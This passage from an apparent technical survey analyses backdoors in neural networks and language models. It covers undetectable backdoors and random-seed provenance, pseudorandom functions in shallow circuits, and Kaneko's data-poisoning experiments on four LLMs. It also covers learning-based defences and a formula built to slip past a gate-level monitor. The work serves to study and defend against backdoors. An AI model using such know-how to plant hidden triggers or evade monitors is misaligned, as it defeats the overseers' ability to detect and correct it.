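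This limit rests on a calculation about probabilities, which holds even if P = NP. It therefore differs from a natural-proofs limit, because a detector that beat it would not break a pseudorandom function or any other piece of cryptography. The theorem needs cryptography only to show that nobody else can efficiently find collisions as good as the attacker's. If the lattice assumption behind this were false, the backdoor would be just as hard to detect, but other people might find equally good collisions without the key.

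### How much evidence is left?

The distance √(m/n) shrinks as n/m grows, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. The 2026 backdoor is detectable under the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues used, and the 2026 paper gives an efficient test that comes close to the theoretical limit. The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. In an honest network the total averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn), and in a backdoored network it is about m lower.

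For a million inputs and m = 100, the total is about 100 million. The backdoor lowers it by about 100, while chance typically moves it by about 14,000, so the test's advantage is about 0.003. The clothing network has 784 inputs and m = 256, which gives a total of about 200,000. The backdoor lowers this by about 256, and the standard deviation is about 630, so the test has a weak but not negligible advantage of about 0.16.

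Small advantages add up over many networks. Suppose a supplier either plants a fresh backdoor of this kind in every network it sells or never plants any. A customer with 100 networks the size of the clothing network could add up their totals and tell which is true about 98% of the time. With a million inputs and m = 100, the customer would need more than 300,000 networks. This is one reason cryptographers require negligible advantages, which stay negligible over any polynomial number of samples.

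The theorem also guarantees little for networks as small as the clothing one. It defines a backdoor's strength as how many times closer the attacker's collisions are than the closest anyone else can efficiently find. The guaranteed strength is at most roughly 2^(n/m)/√(nm), which for the clothing network is about 8/448, or 0.02. A strength below 1 means the attacker has no guaranteed advantage.

Experiments on single layers with 100 inputs produced much stronger backdoors, with planted collisions hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three search algorithms found. But an honest layer of that size would be very unlikely to have such close collisions, so a detector with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor by searching for them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* leaves open whether an efficient detector could do so too. If none can, the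 weights would contain evidence of these stronger backdoors, but finding it would again take too much computation.

### Who chose the random numbers?

A defender can reply that all these white-box theorems let the attacker choose the random numbers in private. It matters who chooses the numbers and how, because publishing them afterwards doesn't help. They look random and, in these models, already appear in the weights.

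Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several parties can generate them together. Supplying the numbers is simple when the first layer is random. The bank picks a short random seed and names a public generator that expands it into weights. When the network arrives, the bank runs the generator itself and compares the output with the first layer. For the clothing network, this means checking 200,704 numbers. If they match, the first layer is honest, and finding a collision in it is as hard for the firm as for anyone else.

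A public seed is less reassuring if the firm chose it, because the firm could have tried many seeds and kept one that suited its purposes. It is even less reassuring if the firm also chose the random number generator, because the generator could have a backdoor too. Dual EC DRBG, a standardised generator, turned out to have one.

If the firm and the bank don't trust each other, they can generate the seed jointly. The firm commits to a random string without revealing it, the bank announces its own string, and the firm then reveals its string. The seed is the exclusive-or of the two strings, so it is random as long as at least one side chose its string at random.

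Letting the customer choose would rule out one honest use of the same mathematics, which is proving who made a model. A trainer who secretly knows a collision can later reveal it as proof, and anybody can check it by running the model on two inputs.

A trustworthy seed protects only the random part of training. The firm could still tamper with the layers it trains, so the bank would have to repeat the training or demand a cryptographic proof that the firm ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. They see a more serious problem when a bank hires the firm for its expertise and not only for its computing power, because the bank may not know which algorithm the firm should run.

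Records can help against obfuscated backdoors too. Christiano and colleagues note that the unpunctured key K in their construction would make the trigger easy to detect. A defender who also had the obfuscator's random bits wouldn't need a trigger, because they could rebuild the original network from K and check whether the one they received is identical. Christiano and colleagues call for versions of their game in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.

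The value of a record depends on whether the defender can detect a false one. An attacker who delivers an obfuscated backdoor can't simply pass off a false K as real, because rebuilding the network from it would almost certainly give a different result. But an attacker who planted a collision can falsely write in the training log that the first layer came from an honest random source, and the defender can't detect the lie from the weights. To rule this out, the defender needs to have supplied the randomness, helped generate it, or received proof of where it came from.

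## Can neural networks compute pseudorandom functions, and can training instil them?

Under a standard assumption from number theory, a fairly small neural network with four layers of threshold gates can compute a pseudorandom function (PRF). An attacker who writes a model's weights directly can therefore put a PRF inside it. An attacker who can only train the model on labelled examples can't, because any efficient training procedure that learned the function from examples could also be used to distinguish it from a random function.

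### A pseudorandom function in four layers

Naor and Reingold (2004), in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, built a PRF that shallow circuits can compute. Its key consists of a large prime P, a prime Q that divides P − 1, a number g whose powers modulo P repeat after exactly Q steps, and secret numbers a0, a1, …, an, each less than Q. For an n-bit input x, the function is

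F(x) = g^(a0 · ∏ ai) mod P,

where the product runs over the positions i at which x has a 1.

For example, let P = 23, Q = 11 and g = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps because 2^11 = 2,048 is 1 more than a multiple of 23. Let a0 = 3, a1 = 5, a2 = 7 and a3 = 4. The input 101 selects a1 and a3, so the exponent is a0 · a1 · a3 = 3 · 5 · 4 = 60. This is 5 more than a multiple of 11, so the output is 2^5 = 32, or 9 modulo 23. The input 100 gives 16, and 111 gives 4.

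With numbers this small, anyone could list all the powers of g and work out the key, but nobody knows an efficient way to do this with primes hundreds of digits long. Suppose an adversary has seen the outputs for 000, 100 and 010 and wants the one for 110. If we write h for g^a0, the adversary has h, h^a1 and h^a2 and needs h^(a1·a2). An eavesdropper on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a common way for two computers to agree on a secret, faces the same problem. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption states that, given g^a and g^b, no efficient algorithm can even distinguish g^(ab) from a random power of g.

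Naor and Reingold proved that if this assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish F from a function that returns random powers of g. Their proof resembles the one for the Goldreich–Goldwasser–Micali tree. F reads the input bit by bit, keeping its current value for each 0 and raising it to the power ai for each 1. A test with advantage ε would break the assumption with advantage ε/n, however many queries it made. Naor and Reingold also built a version with a single output bit, as a classifier needs, which is secure if factoring is hard. Neither assumption is certain to last. Aaronson expects AI systems to find algorithms that break some cryptosystems now in use, though he does not know the details.

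F needs little depth because it consists of two products of many numbers. The first multiplies the selected ai to get the exponent. For the second, the circuit writes the exponent in binary and multiplies the matching entries from a stored list of g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on. In the example, 5 is 4 + 1, so 2^5 is 2^4 times 2^1. Threshold circuits can multiply many numbers together in constant depth, so F is in TC0. Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks later reduced the depth to four and showed that depth two is too shallow for a PRF. The stored powers depend only on the key, so an attacker can compute them in advance and put them in the weights. Replacing each threshold gate with two ReLUs then gives a ReLU network about eight layers deep.

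If factoring is hard enough, the natural proofs barrier therefore applies to TC0 as well as P/poly. It doesn't apply to AC0, which has no threshold gates. Xu explains in *Separating Circuits* that AC0 can't compute PRFs because its functions depend almost entirely on combinations of a few input bits. As a result, a simple test can distinguish AC0 functions from random ones. Flipping one randomly chosen bit of a long random input rarely changes the output of an AC0 function, but it changes a random function's output half the time.

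### What can a transformer compute in one pass?

Most language models are transformers, which pass their whole input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes weighted averages of information from other positions. Whether a transformer can count using these averages depends on how precisely it stores numbers. It needs about log n bits of precision to count the ones among n positions, so it needs about 10 bits to distinguish 500 ones from 501 among 1,000 positions.

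*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that everything a transformer computes in one pass is in TC0 if its precision grows like log n, where n is the input length, and in AC0 if its precision stays constant. A constant-precision transformer therefore can't compute a pseudorandom function in one pass.

These are upper limits, but an attacker needs to know what transformers can actually compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with log n bits of precision can compute everything in TC0, including Naor and Reingold's function, if the list of numbers they keep for each position may grow polynomially with n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that lists of constant length are enough if the input includes extra blank positions for working space, but only for circuits that a program with very little memory can generate. A random key doesn't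 come from such a program, so it would have to be part of the input, where a defender could read it.

These results describe how transformers behave as inputs grow without limit. A real model has a fixed number of layers, fixed precision and a maximum input length, so the results can't establish what it can compute. But Kaneko cites a more direct demonstration. In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions straight into a transformer's weights.

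### A depth bound that avoids the barrier

Lower bounds, which prove that shallow networks are too weak for some task, might offer a way to rule out hidden cryptography. Krishnan and Mossel proved a strong lower bound for ReLU networks. Their bound avoids the natural proofs barrier, but it can't rule out pseudorandom functions.

Each input bit of their function controls whether one of the first n primes is included in a product, and the output is the square root of that product. For n = 2, the four possible outputs are 1, √2, √3 and √6. None of these is a sum of rational multiples of the others, and the same is true of the 2^n outputs for any n.

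A ReLU either passes on its input unchanged or returns 0, so for any given input, the network's output is a sum over the paths from the input layer to the output. Each path contributes either nothing or a fixed number, the product of the weights along it. A network with d layers of width w has at most roughly w^d paths, so every output is a sum of numbers from a single list of about that length. By linear algebra, 2^n independent outputs require a list of at least 2^n numbers, so w^d must be at least about 2^n. For n = 100, this bound requires a width of about a million neurons for a network with five layers, but only a couple of neurons per layer for one with 101 layers.

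This isn't a natural proof, because it uses a property of the outputs' exact real values. A truth table of 0s and 1s doesn't contain those values, so Razborov and Rudich's theorem doesn't apply.

But the bound applies only to computing the function exactly, to all of its infinitely many digits. Krishnan and Mossel point out that a TC0 circuit of size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N binary digits by adding the logarithms of the selected numbers and exponentiating the sum. A shallow network of moderate size could therefore get the first thousand digits right.

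A loan classifier's output is Boolean, and Krishnan and Mossel show why their method won't easily extend to such outputs. Suppose someone proved that ReLU networks of polynomial width and precision need more and more layers to compute some explicit Boolean function as n grows. Since ReLUs can imitate threshold gates, that function would lie outside TC0. Proving that an explicit function lies outside TC0 was still a central open problem in mid-2026. The proof would also have to be non-natural if TC0 contains PRFs, as it probably does.

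Other recent lower bounds for threshold circuits apply only to depth two. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the lower bound on the number of gates above n², after a decade in which the best bounds were below it. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) proved that such circuits need nearly n³ connections to solve a certain very hard problem.

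### Learning a PRF would break it

The existence of suitable weights doesn't mean training will find them. Suppose somebody trains a network on 10,000 inputs and outputs of a one-bit PRF, and the network then predicts the output on new inputs with 60% accuracy. No network could do that for a random function, whose values on new inputs are independent of its values on the training inputs. So anyone could test whether an unknown function is the PRF by querying it 10,000 times, training a network on the answers and checking its predictions on new inputs. If the training is efficient, this test breaks the PRF.

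Naor and Reingold credit the observation to Leslie Valiant. It holds for every efficient learning method, including those that choose their own inputs, so no improvement in training could overcome it without breaking the cryptography. A network may still memorise its training examples, since that requires no insight into the function.

### Why gradient descent fails on parities

Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, also has trouble learning much simpler rules. The standard example is the parity of a secret subset of the input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of bits in the subset are 1.

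At each step, gradient descent calculates how the average error would change if each weight changed slightly. For a common measure of error, the labels affect this calculation only through correlations, which are averages of the label multiplied by some quantity the current network computes. The secret subset can guide training only if it noticeably affects these correlations.

Any one quantity has almost no correlation with most parities. The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. The squares of a quantity's correlations with all 2^n parities therefore add up to at most 1 (after suitable scaling), so at most a million parities can have a correlation above 0.001 with it. The statistical-query dimension of a family of rules is, roughly, the largest number of its rules that are nearly uncorrelated with each other. For parities, it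 is 2^n.

For n = 100 there are about 10^30 parities. Suppose a network has a billion weights and trains for a million steps, with a million examples in each step. Sampling noise then hides correlations much below 0.001. Training measures 10^15 correlations, one for each weight at each step, and each could reveal at most a million parities. Together they could reveal at most 10^21, which is less than one in a billion of the possibilities. For nearly every secret subset, the gradients therefore look as they would if the labels were random.

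This calculation assumes that noise completely hides a small correlation, but real training uses individual examples, which contain more information than noisy averages. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the lower bounds apply most directly to an idealised method that computes gradients over the entire input distribution and adds random noise. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent can't learn all ReLU networks of width proportional to n in polynomially many steps, because some of them compute parities. The proof doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the usual method in practice, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. It also doesn't rule out that most networks might be easy to learn.

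*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) calls the argument "merely a heuristic" for stochastic gradient descent. It mentions a network on which stochastic gradient descent does learn parities, but only because the network's very unnatural design makes training imitate Gaussian elimination. Gaussian elimination learns parities easily, because each labelled example gives an equation about which bits are in the subset, and slightly more than n examples usually determine the subset. So parities, unlike PRFs, are hard only for certain kinds of learner.

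Gradient descent can also learn parities of only a few bits. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), learning the parity of k bits out of d takes around d^(k−1) examples. For d = 100, that is about 10,000 examples for three secret bits and about 10^18 for ten. Success can come without much warning, as in earlier work by Barak and colleagues described in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), where gradient descent gradually strengthened the relevant inputs while the network's performance barely changed for a long time.

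### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko used the link between training and learning to make a general argument about poisoned data. In it, an attacker wants a model to misbehave on every input that satisfies a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample of inputs according to V, and the model learns in training to misbehave on those labelled 1.

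The main condition is that V affects the training only through these labels and the input distribution D, which the attacker may choose with V in mind. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers used in training can't depend on V. The defender knows the training procedure but not V.

Let S be the labelled sample and Train(S) the finished model. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise. Kaneko defines

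h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To compute h(x), we train a model on the sample and see whether it misbehaves on x. If the attack worked, the model misbehaves on most triggers and on few other inputs, so h(x) usually equals V(x). The training procedure has therefore learned V from labelled examples. If the model behaves normally on 10% of triggers and misbehaves on 4% of other inputs, and D contains equal numbers of each, then h is wrong 7% of the time.

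A defender with as many labelled examples from D as the attacker used can run the same procedure and typically approximate the rule V just as well. So if no efficient algorithm can learn V from labelled examples, no efficient attacker can use such examples to install it.

This is stronger than saying the rule can't be a PRF. A PRF must look random to every efficient test, whereas Kaneko excludes any installed rule that defenders can't approximate to some fixed accuracy.

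A secret key doesn't change the result. If the model receives the key as part of its input or system prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. Kaneko extends the argument to models trained on human preferences, provided somebody could efficiently produce the poisoned preference data from a labelled sample.

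The argument requires the model to misbehave on triggers and behave normally on other inputs. A model that misbehaves on every input responds to all the triggers, but it hasn't learned the rule that distinguishes them from other inputs.

### The defender still needs triggers

A defender who has the model can easily label an input by running the model on it and seeing whether it misbehaves. Finding inputs that make it misbehave is harder. Suppose the only trigger is a random 128-bit password, and half the attacker's training examples contain it. One labelled example containing the password reveals the whole rule, but a bank that sees only ordinary loan applications will almost certainly never come across one.

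Kaneko's theorem concerns a defender who wants to reconstruct a rule from representative examples. It doesn't show how to detect a backdoor without them, so it doesn't contradict the results about hidden triggers in readable circuits. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, or from investigations after an attack.

### Experiments on four language models

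Kaneko tested the argument on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and the rest had weight 0, so an input was a trigger whenever the number in that position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, and a small change to the input can then flip the answer. For example, with just three weights, 300, 7 and 512, the input (5, 100, 3) has a weighted sum of 3,736. The remainder is 664, so the input is a trigger. Changing the 5 to a 4 makes the remainder 364, so the input is no longer a trigger.

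Learning the hard rule from examples is a case of the Learning With Rounding problem, which cryptographers have used to build pseudorandom functions. The hard rules are also nearly uncorrelated with one another, so gradient descent should fail on them for the same reason it fails on parities.

The attacker trained each model to give a fixed hostile reply to triggers. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an input was a trigger, using as many examples as the attacker. Half of all inputs were triggers, so guessing would score 0.50. Accuracy on new inputs ranged across the four models as follows:

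| Triggers in training | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The two rules were equally secret, but only the easy one could be learned, and the defender learned it almost as well as the attacker did. With the hard rule, the attacker's models misbehaved about as often on other inputs as on triggers. Llama, for example, gave the hostile reply to 30% of triggers and 30% of other inputs.

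The attacker's models had nonetheless memorised much of their training data. With the hard rule, their accuracy on that data was between 0.82 and 0.87. A model with an accuracy of 0.82 must respond to at least 64% of its training triggers. An attacker could therefore still use many of those triggers, like a list of passwords, even though the model had learned no rule for producing new ones. A defender could block any triggers they found, but the experiment provides no way to find the rest.

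The hard rule was also weaker than real cryptography, since Learning With Rounding is believed to be hard when the lists of numbers are much longer than the 16 used here. At this size, Kaneko relies on the rule being hard specifically for gradient-based learners. The result supports the prediction that ordinary training can't install such rules, but it doesn't test whether every efficient algorithm would fail.

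### Triggers made of several strings

Kaneko's second experiment used a kind of rule more common in backdoor research. An input was a trigger if it contained all k secret strings, with k ranging from 1 to 10. Some of the other inputs contained up to k − 1 of them, so the models had to learn that all k were necessary. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each roughly three times the last.

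Both sides needed more examples as k grew. At every k, the attacker's median requirement was either the same as the defender's or one sample size smaller. The defender's slight disadvantage came from training a model to answer "yes" or "no". If the defender had repeated the attacker's procedure, their requirements would have matched.

Kaneko then tested the defender without ready-made labels. The defender used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a backdoored model for strings likely to produce a given response, then put these strings into inputs and ran the model to see which ones worked. With one or two strings, this was as good as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it required about one step up in sample size. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed.

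This is the most encouraging result for a defender who starts with only the model, because it shows that finding triggers is sometimes practical. But Piccolo searched for inputs that produced the attacker's exact reply, which a real defender may not know. The growing number of failures also suggests that the effort needed to find triggers, which the theorem leaves out, rises quickly as the rule gets more complicated.

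A third experiment tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's average accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but they offered no protection against a defender who had labelled examples.

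### Other ways to install a rule

An attacker who wants cryptographic protection has to get the rule into the model by some route other than labels. Kaneko classifies earlier backdoors by the route they used:

| How the rule reaches the model | Example | Property claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Triggers based on sentence structure, style or word patterns | Evades particular detectors |
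| Poisoned human preferences | Attacks on preference training | Persists in the model |
| Direct change to the model | Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor | Undetectable with black-box access |
| Random numbers used in training | Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor | Undetectable with white-box access |
| Weights written directly | Draguns and colleagues' compiled cryptography | Defenders can't elicit the behaviour |
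| Free choice of the function | Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated circuits | Defenders can't recognise a trigger when it arrives |

The cryptographic backdoors are all in the last four rows. Kaneko found no poisoning attack that had achieved cryptographic protection.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover every kind of data poisoning. An attacker who supplies training data controls the inputs as well as the labels, and could design the inputs using a secret key. The theorem doesn't apply if those inputs differ in distribution from the ones on which the backdoor is meant to work. An attacker might also include worked solutions in the training data. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* found that showing a model parts of the solution let it learn a task built from parities that it couldn't learn by standard methods. Intermediate steps calculated from a secret key would give the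 model information that the labels alone don't contain.

The theorem applies to a bank that trains a trusted model itself on ordinary inputs labelled by a stranger. It may not apply if the stranger also wrote the inputs, and it offers no protection if the stranger supplies finished weights.

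## For which classes of functions is detection provably possible?

Theorem 5.5 rules out an efficient method that protects every polynomial-size circuit, but few customers need one. For example, a bank that buys only decision trees needs a defence only for that class. Christiano and colleagues studied which classes of functions a defender can protect, and found that whether a class can be protected is closely connected to how easily an algorithm can learn it from examples.

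Their positive results all assume that the defender has the suspect input as well as the function. Without that input, the problem can be harder than the NP-complete ones. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a standard trigger for image classifiers, a small patch that forces one particular answer whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is complete for Σ₂P, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. Even checking a proposed patch is hard, because the patch has to work on every possible image.

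### PAC learning and VC dimension

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition of learning from examples in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets it out as follows. The learner knows a class of functions but not which function f in the class it faces. It receives random inputs x from an unknown distribution D, each with its label f(x), and must output a hypothesis h with

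Pr(h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ η,

where η is an error rate chosen in advance. It may fail to do so with some small probability, because the examples might happen to be unrepresentative. The hypothesis is then "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm achieves this for every f in the class and every D, in time polynomial in n, 1/η and the inverse of the failure probability.

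Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant meets every condition on some secret list, such as "has a job" and "has never been bankrupt". Each application answers n yes-or-no questions. The learner starts with all 2n possible conditions (a yes or a no to each question) and crosses out any that an approved applicant fails. The remaining list always includes the bank's real conditions, so the learner never approves anyone the bank would reject. It can reject applicants the bank would approve, because its list may still include conditions the bank doesn't require, but it soon crosses out any of these that approved applicants often fail.

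The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "approve if income is above θ" have VC dimension 1. A single applicant can get either label, depending on θ, but no θ approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. Labelling k inputs in every way takes at least 2^k different functions. There are 3^n lists of conditions of the kind above, since for each of the n questions a list can require a yes, require a no or ignore the answer, so their VC dimension is at most about 1.58n. According to ARC, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

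VC dimension determines roughly how many examples a learner needs with unlimited computing time. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a method that takes m − 1 examples labelled by a function from a class of VC dimension d and predicts the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

In the game, the defender receives a function f′ and an input x′, which are either the original f with a random input or the backdoored f* with its trigger. Knowing f(x′) would be enough to win, because f(x′) differs from f′(x′) exactly when x′ is a trigger.

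Christiano and colleagues' defender estimates f(x′) by relearning f. The defender runs f′ on random inputs, treats the answers as labelled examples of f, and uses Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method to predict the label of x′. The defender repeats this many times with fresh examples and flags x′ if most predictions disagree with f′(x′).

Too few examples give poor predictions, but too many will probably include an input on which f* differs from f, and a single wrong label could spoil the prediction. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples each time, where ε is the largest share of inputs that the backdoor may change.

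Suppose the VC dimension is 10^6 and ε is 10^-9. Each round then uses 2 × 10^8 examples. The chance that any of them has a wrong label is at most (2 × 10^8) × 10^-9 = 20%. If all the labels are correct, the prediction is wrong at most 10^6 / (2 × 10^8) = 0.5% of the time.

If the function is clean, the vote is wrong only if more than half of the predictions are wrong. Their average error rate is at most 0.5%, so this happens with probability at most 1%. If the function has a backdoor, the vote can fail only if wrong labels affect at least a quarter of the rounds, or if at least a quarter of the predictions would have been wrong even with correct labels. Wrong labels affect each round independently, so after 2,000 rounds the first event has a probability below 1 in 20,000. More rounds don't reduce the probability of the second, because some inputs may be hard to predict every time, but that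 probability is at most four times 0.5%, or 2%. Each case occurs half the time, so the defender wins with probability at least about 98.5%.

No defender could do much better. A VC dimension of a million means that the class can label some set of a million inputs in every possible way. The attacker gives each of these inputs probability 10^-9, except for one that gets the remaining probability, and labels the rare ones at random. If the trigger is a rare input, the attacker flips its label and changes nothing else. Random labels with one flipped are still random, so the defender can only guess. The rare inputs have a total probability of about 0.001, which limits the defender to about a 99.95% chance of winning.

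In general, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. More precisely, unless guessing does better, it lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. If the backdoor in the example could change one input in a million instead of one in a billion, the attacker could reduce the defender to tossing a coin.

ARC argues that this condition on ε is reasonable for large networks. If a network behaved badly on much more than a 1/d fraction of inputs, training on a number of examples proportional to its parameter count would often expose the behaviour and remove it. The VC bounds are also notoriously pessimistic about neural networks, and when learning works better than they suggest, a defence that relies on learning does too.

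But the method requires a huge amount of computation. Producing the labels in the example takes 400 billion runs of the network, and the prediction method itself takes exponential time. ARC also doubts that the method would catch a deceptive AI system, because training a new model from scratch could reproduce whatever made the first one deceptive.

Christiano and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no relearning. The defender draws one function h at random from the class and flags x′ if h(x′) differs from f′(x′). The probability of drawing h is proportional to exp(−|h − f′|/ε), where |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two functions disagree, so the draw strongly favours functions close to f′. Since f and f* disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, replacing one with the other changes the probability of drawing any given h by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. So if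 a function drawn near f would get a random trigger wrong 0.1% of the time, one drawn near f* gets it wrong at most 0.74% of the time. The failure probability also gains an extra factor of log(1/(dε)), which is about 7 in the example. Christiano and colleagues think approximations to this method are more promising in practice, since a defender might get a reasonable h by making small random changes to a network's weights.

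### When the defender has to be fast

The defence becomes efficient if an efficient PAC learner replaces the exponential-time prediction method, so every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The secret lists of loan conditions are one such class. To win 99% of the time, the defender relearns the function 922 times, each time with an error rate and a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,200. Kaneko's argument about poisoned data uses learning in a similar way.

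The converse fails, at least in the random oracle model, where every program can consult the same huge table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues define a function for each n-bit key K, which appends the input x to K and returns the table's entry for the combined string. These functions are easy to compute but not efficiently learnable. Labelled examples reveal nothing about other entries in the table, so the learner would have to find K among 2^n possibilities.

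A defender can win on this class simply by accepting every function. Almost certainly, any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f to count as a backdoor.

This example is rather artificial, so Christiano and colleagues extend it by adding functions that return a different value on one chosen input. Each added function's description states that input. The attacker now has valid backdoors to choose from, but the defender only has to check whether x′ is the input stated in the description. The extended class is still not learnable.

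They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random table if one-way functions exist. But two keys of a pseudorandom function might give nearly identical functions, which would give the attacker a backdoor. If the conjecture is true, a class that pseudorandomness makes impossible to learn can still be defended. The attacker in Theorem 5.5 also needs obfuscation to hide the change.

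### Decision trees and deep leaves

Decision trees are a more natural class for which defence is easier than learning. To evaluate a decision tree, we start at the root and check one bit of the input, going left if it is 0 and right if it is 1. We repeat this at each new node until we reach a leaf, which gives the answer. The size of a tree is its number of leaves.

Christiano and colleagues' defender runs the tree on the suspect input and flags the input if it ends at a very deep leaf. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random bits. To reach a particular leaf at depth 30, an input must have the right values for 30 different bits, which happens with probability 2^-30. There are at most 1,000 leaves at depth 30 or more, so a random input reaches one of them with probability at most 1,000 · 2^-30, which is just under one in a million. (If all the leaves were at similar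 depths, they would be only about 10 levels down.)

A backdoor that changes very few inputs forces the trigger to a deep leaf. Let a be the depth of the leaf that the trigger reaches in the original tree, and b the depth of the one it reaches in the backdoored tree. Now take all the inputs that match the trigger on every bit checked along either path. They reach the same two leaves as the trigger, so the two trees disagree on all of them. The paths check at most a + b different bits, so these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. A backdoor that changes at most a share ε of inputs must therefore satisfy

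2^−(a+b) ≤ ε.

If ε is 2^-59, a + b must be at least 59. The attacker chose the original tree before the referee drew the trigger, so the probability that a exceeds 29 is below one in a million. If a is at most 29, b is at least 30 and the defender flags the trigger.

By accepting more errors, the defender can also protect against backdoors that affect more inputs. Flagging every leaf at depth 20 or more catches backdoors that change the function's output on up to 2^-39 of inputs (about 2 in a trillion), and raises a false alarm on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs.

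This defence takes about as long as running the tree once, and it needs no examples. Learning is much harder. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) notes that statistical-query methods, which use only averages over random examples, need around n^(log n) time to learn polynomial-size trees. Learners that can make membership queries, choosing inputs and asking for their labels, can do it in polynomial time. A defender who has the tree can answer these queries by running it, so learning would also give an efficient defence, but a much slower one than checking the depth.

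The calculation assumes the input bits are independent. If all the bits were always equal, half of all inputs could reach a leaf at depth 30, and the defender would flag them all. Real loan applications fall between these two cases, since income, job and address are related.

### A backdoor with no unusual gates

Checking the depth of a leaf is a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function computes its answer. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that defeats a similar defence, which records the values each gate receives and flags any input that gives some gate an unusual combination.

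The original function is x_n AND x_(n−1). The backdoored formula starts with v = x_1 and then, for i = 2, 3, …, n − 1, replaces v with

(v OR (x_n AND x_i)) AND x_i.

Its answer is the final value of v. If x_n is 1, each step sets v to x_i whatever v was before, so the answer is x_(n−1), which is correct. If x_n is 0, each step replaces v with v AND x_i, so the answer is 1 exactly when x_1 to x_(n−1) are all 1. The original function always returns 0 when x_n is 0, so the two disagree on exactly one input, a row of 1s followed by a 0.

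On this trigger, each OR gate receives a 1 from v and a 0 from its other side. An ordinary input with x_n = 1, x_i = 0 and x_(i−1) = 1 produces the same combination at a gate, and one random input in eight has these values. Christiano and colleagues point out that every gate in the formula receives every possible combination with probability at least 1/8. The trigger as a whole is far rarer, with a probability of 2^-101 for n = 101.

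The evidence appears if the defender first multiplies out the formula, which gives

(x_1 AND x_2 AND … AND x_(n−1)) OR (x_n AND x_(n−1)).

The first bracket is 1 with probability only 2^−(n−1), so a monitor would detect when the trigger makes it 1. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting formulas in this way as a possible defence. Checking pairs of values in the original formula would also work, because near the end v is rarely 1 when x_n is 0. But another formula might spread the evidence over more gates, and nobody has shown how to choose the right rewriting in general.

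### From natural properties to defences

Natural properties can also provide defences, because they yield learning algorithms. *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) proved that a natural property useful against a sufficiently powerful class of circuits gives an algorithm that learns functions in that class. The learner needs membership queries, and its hypothesis is accurate on uniformly random inputs.

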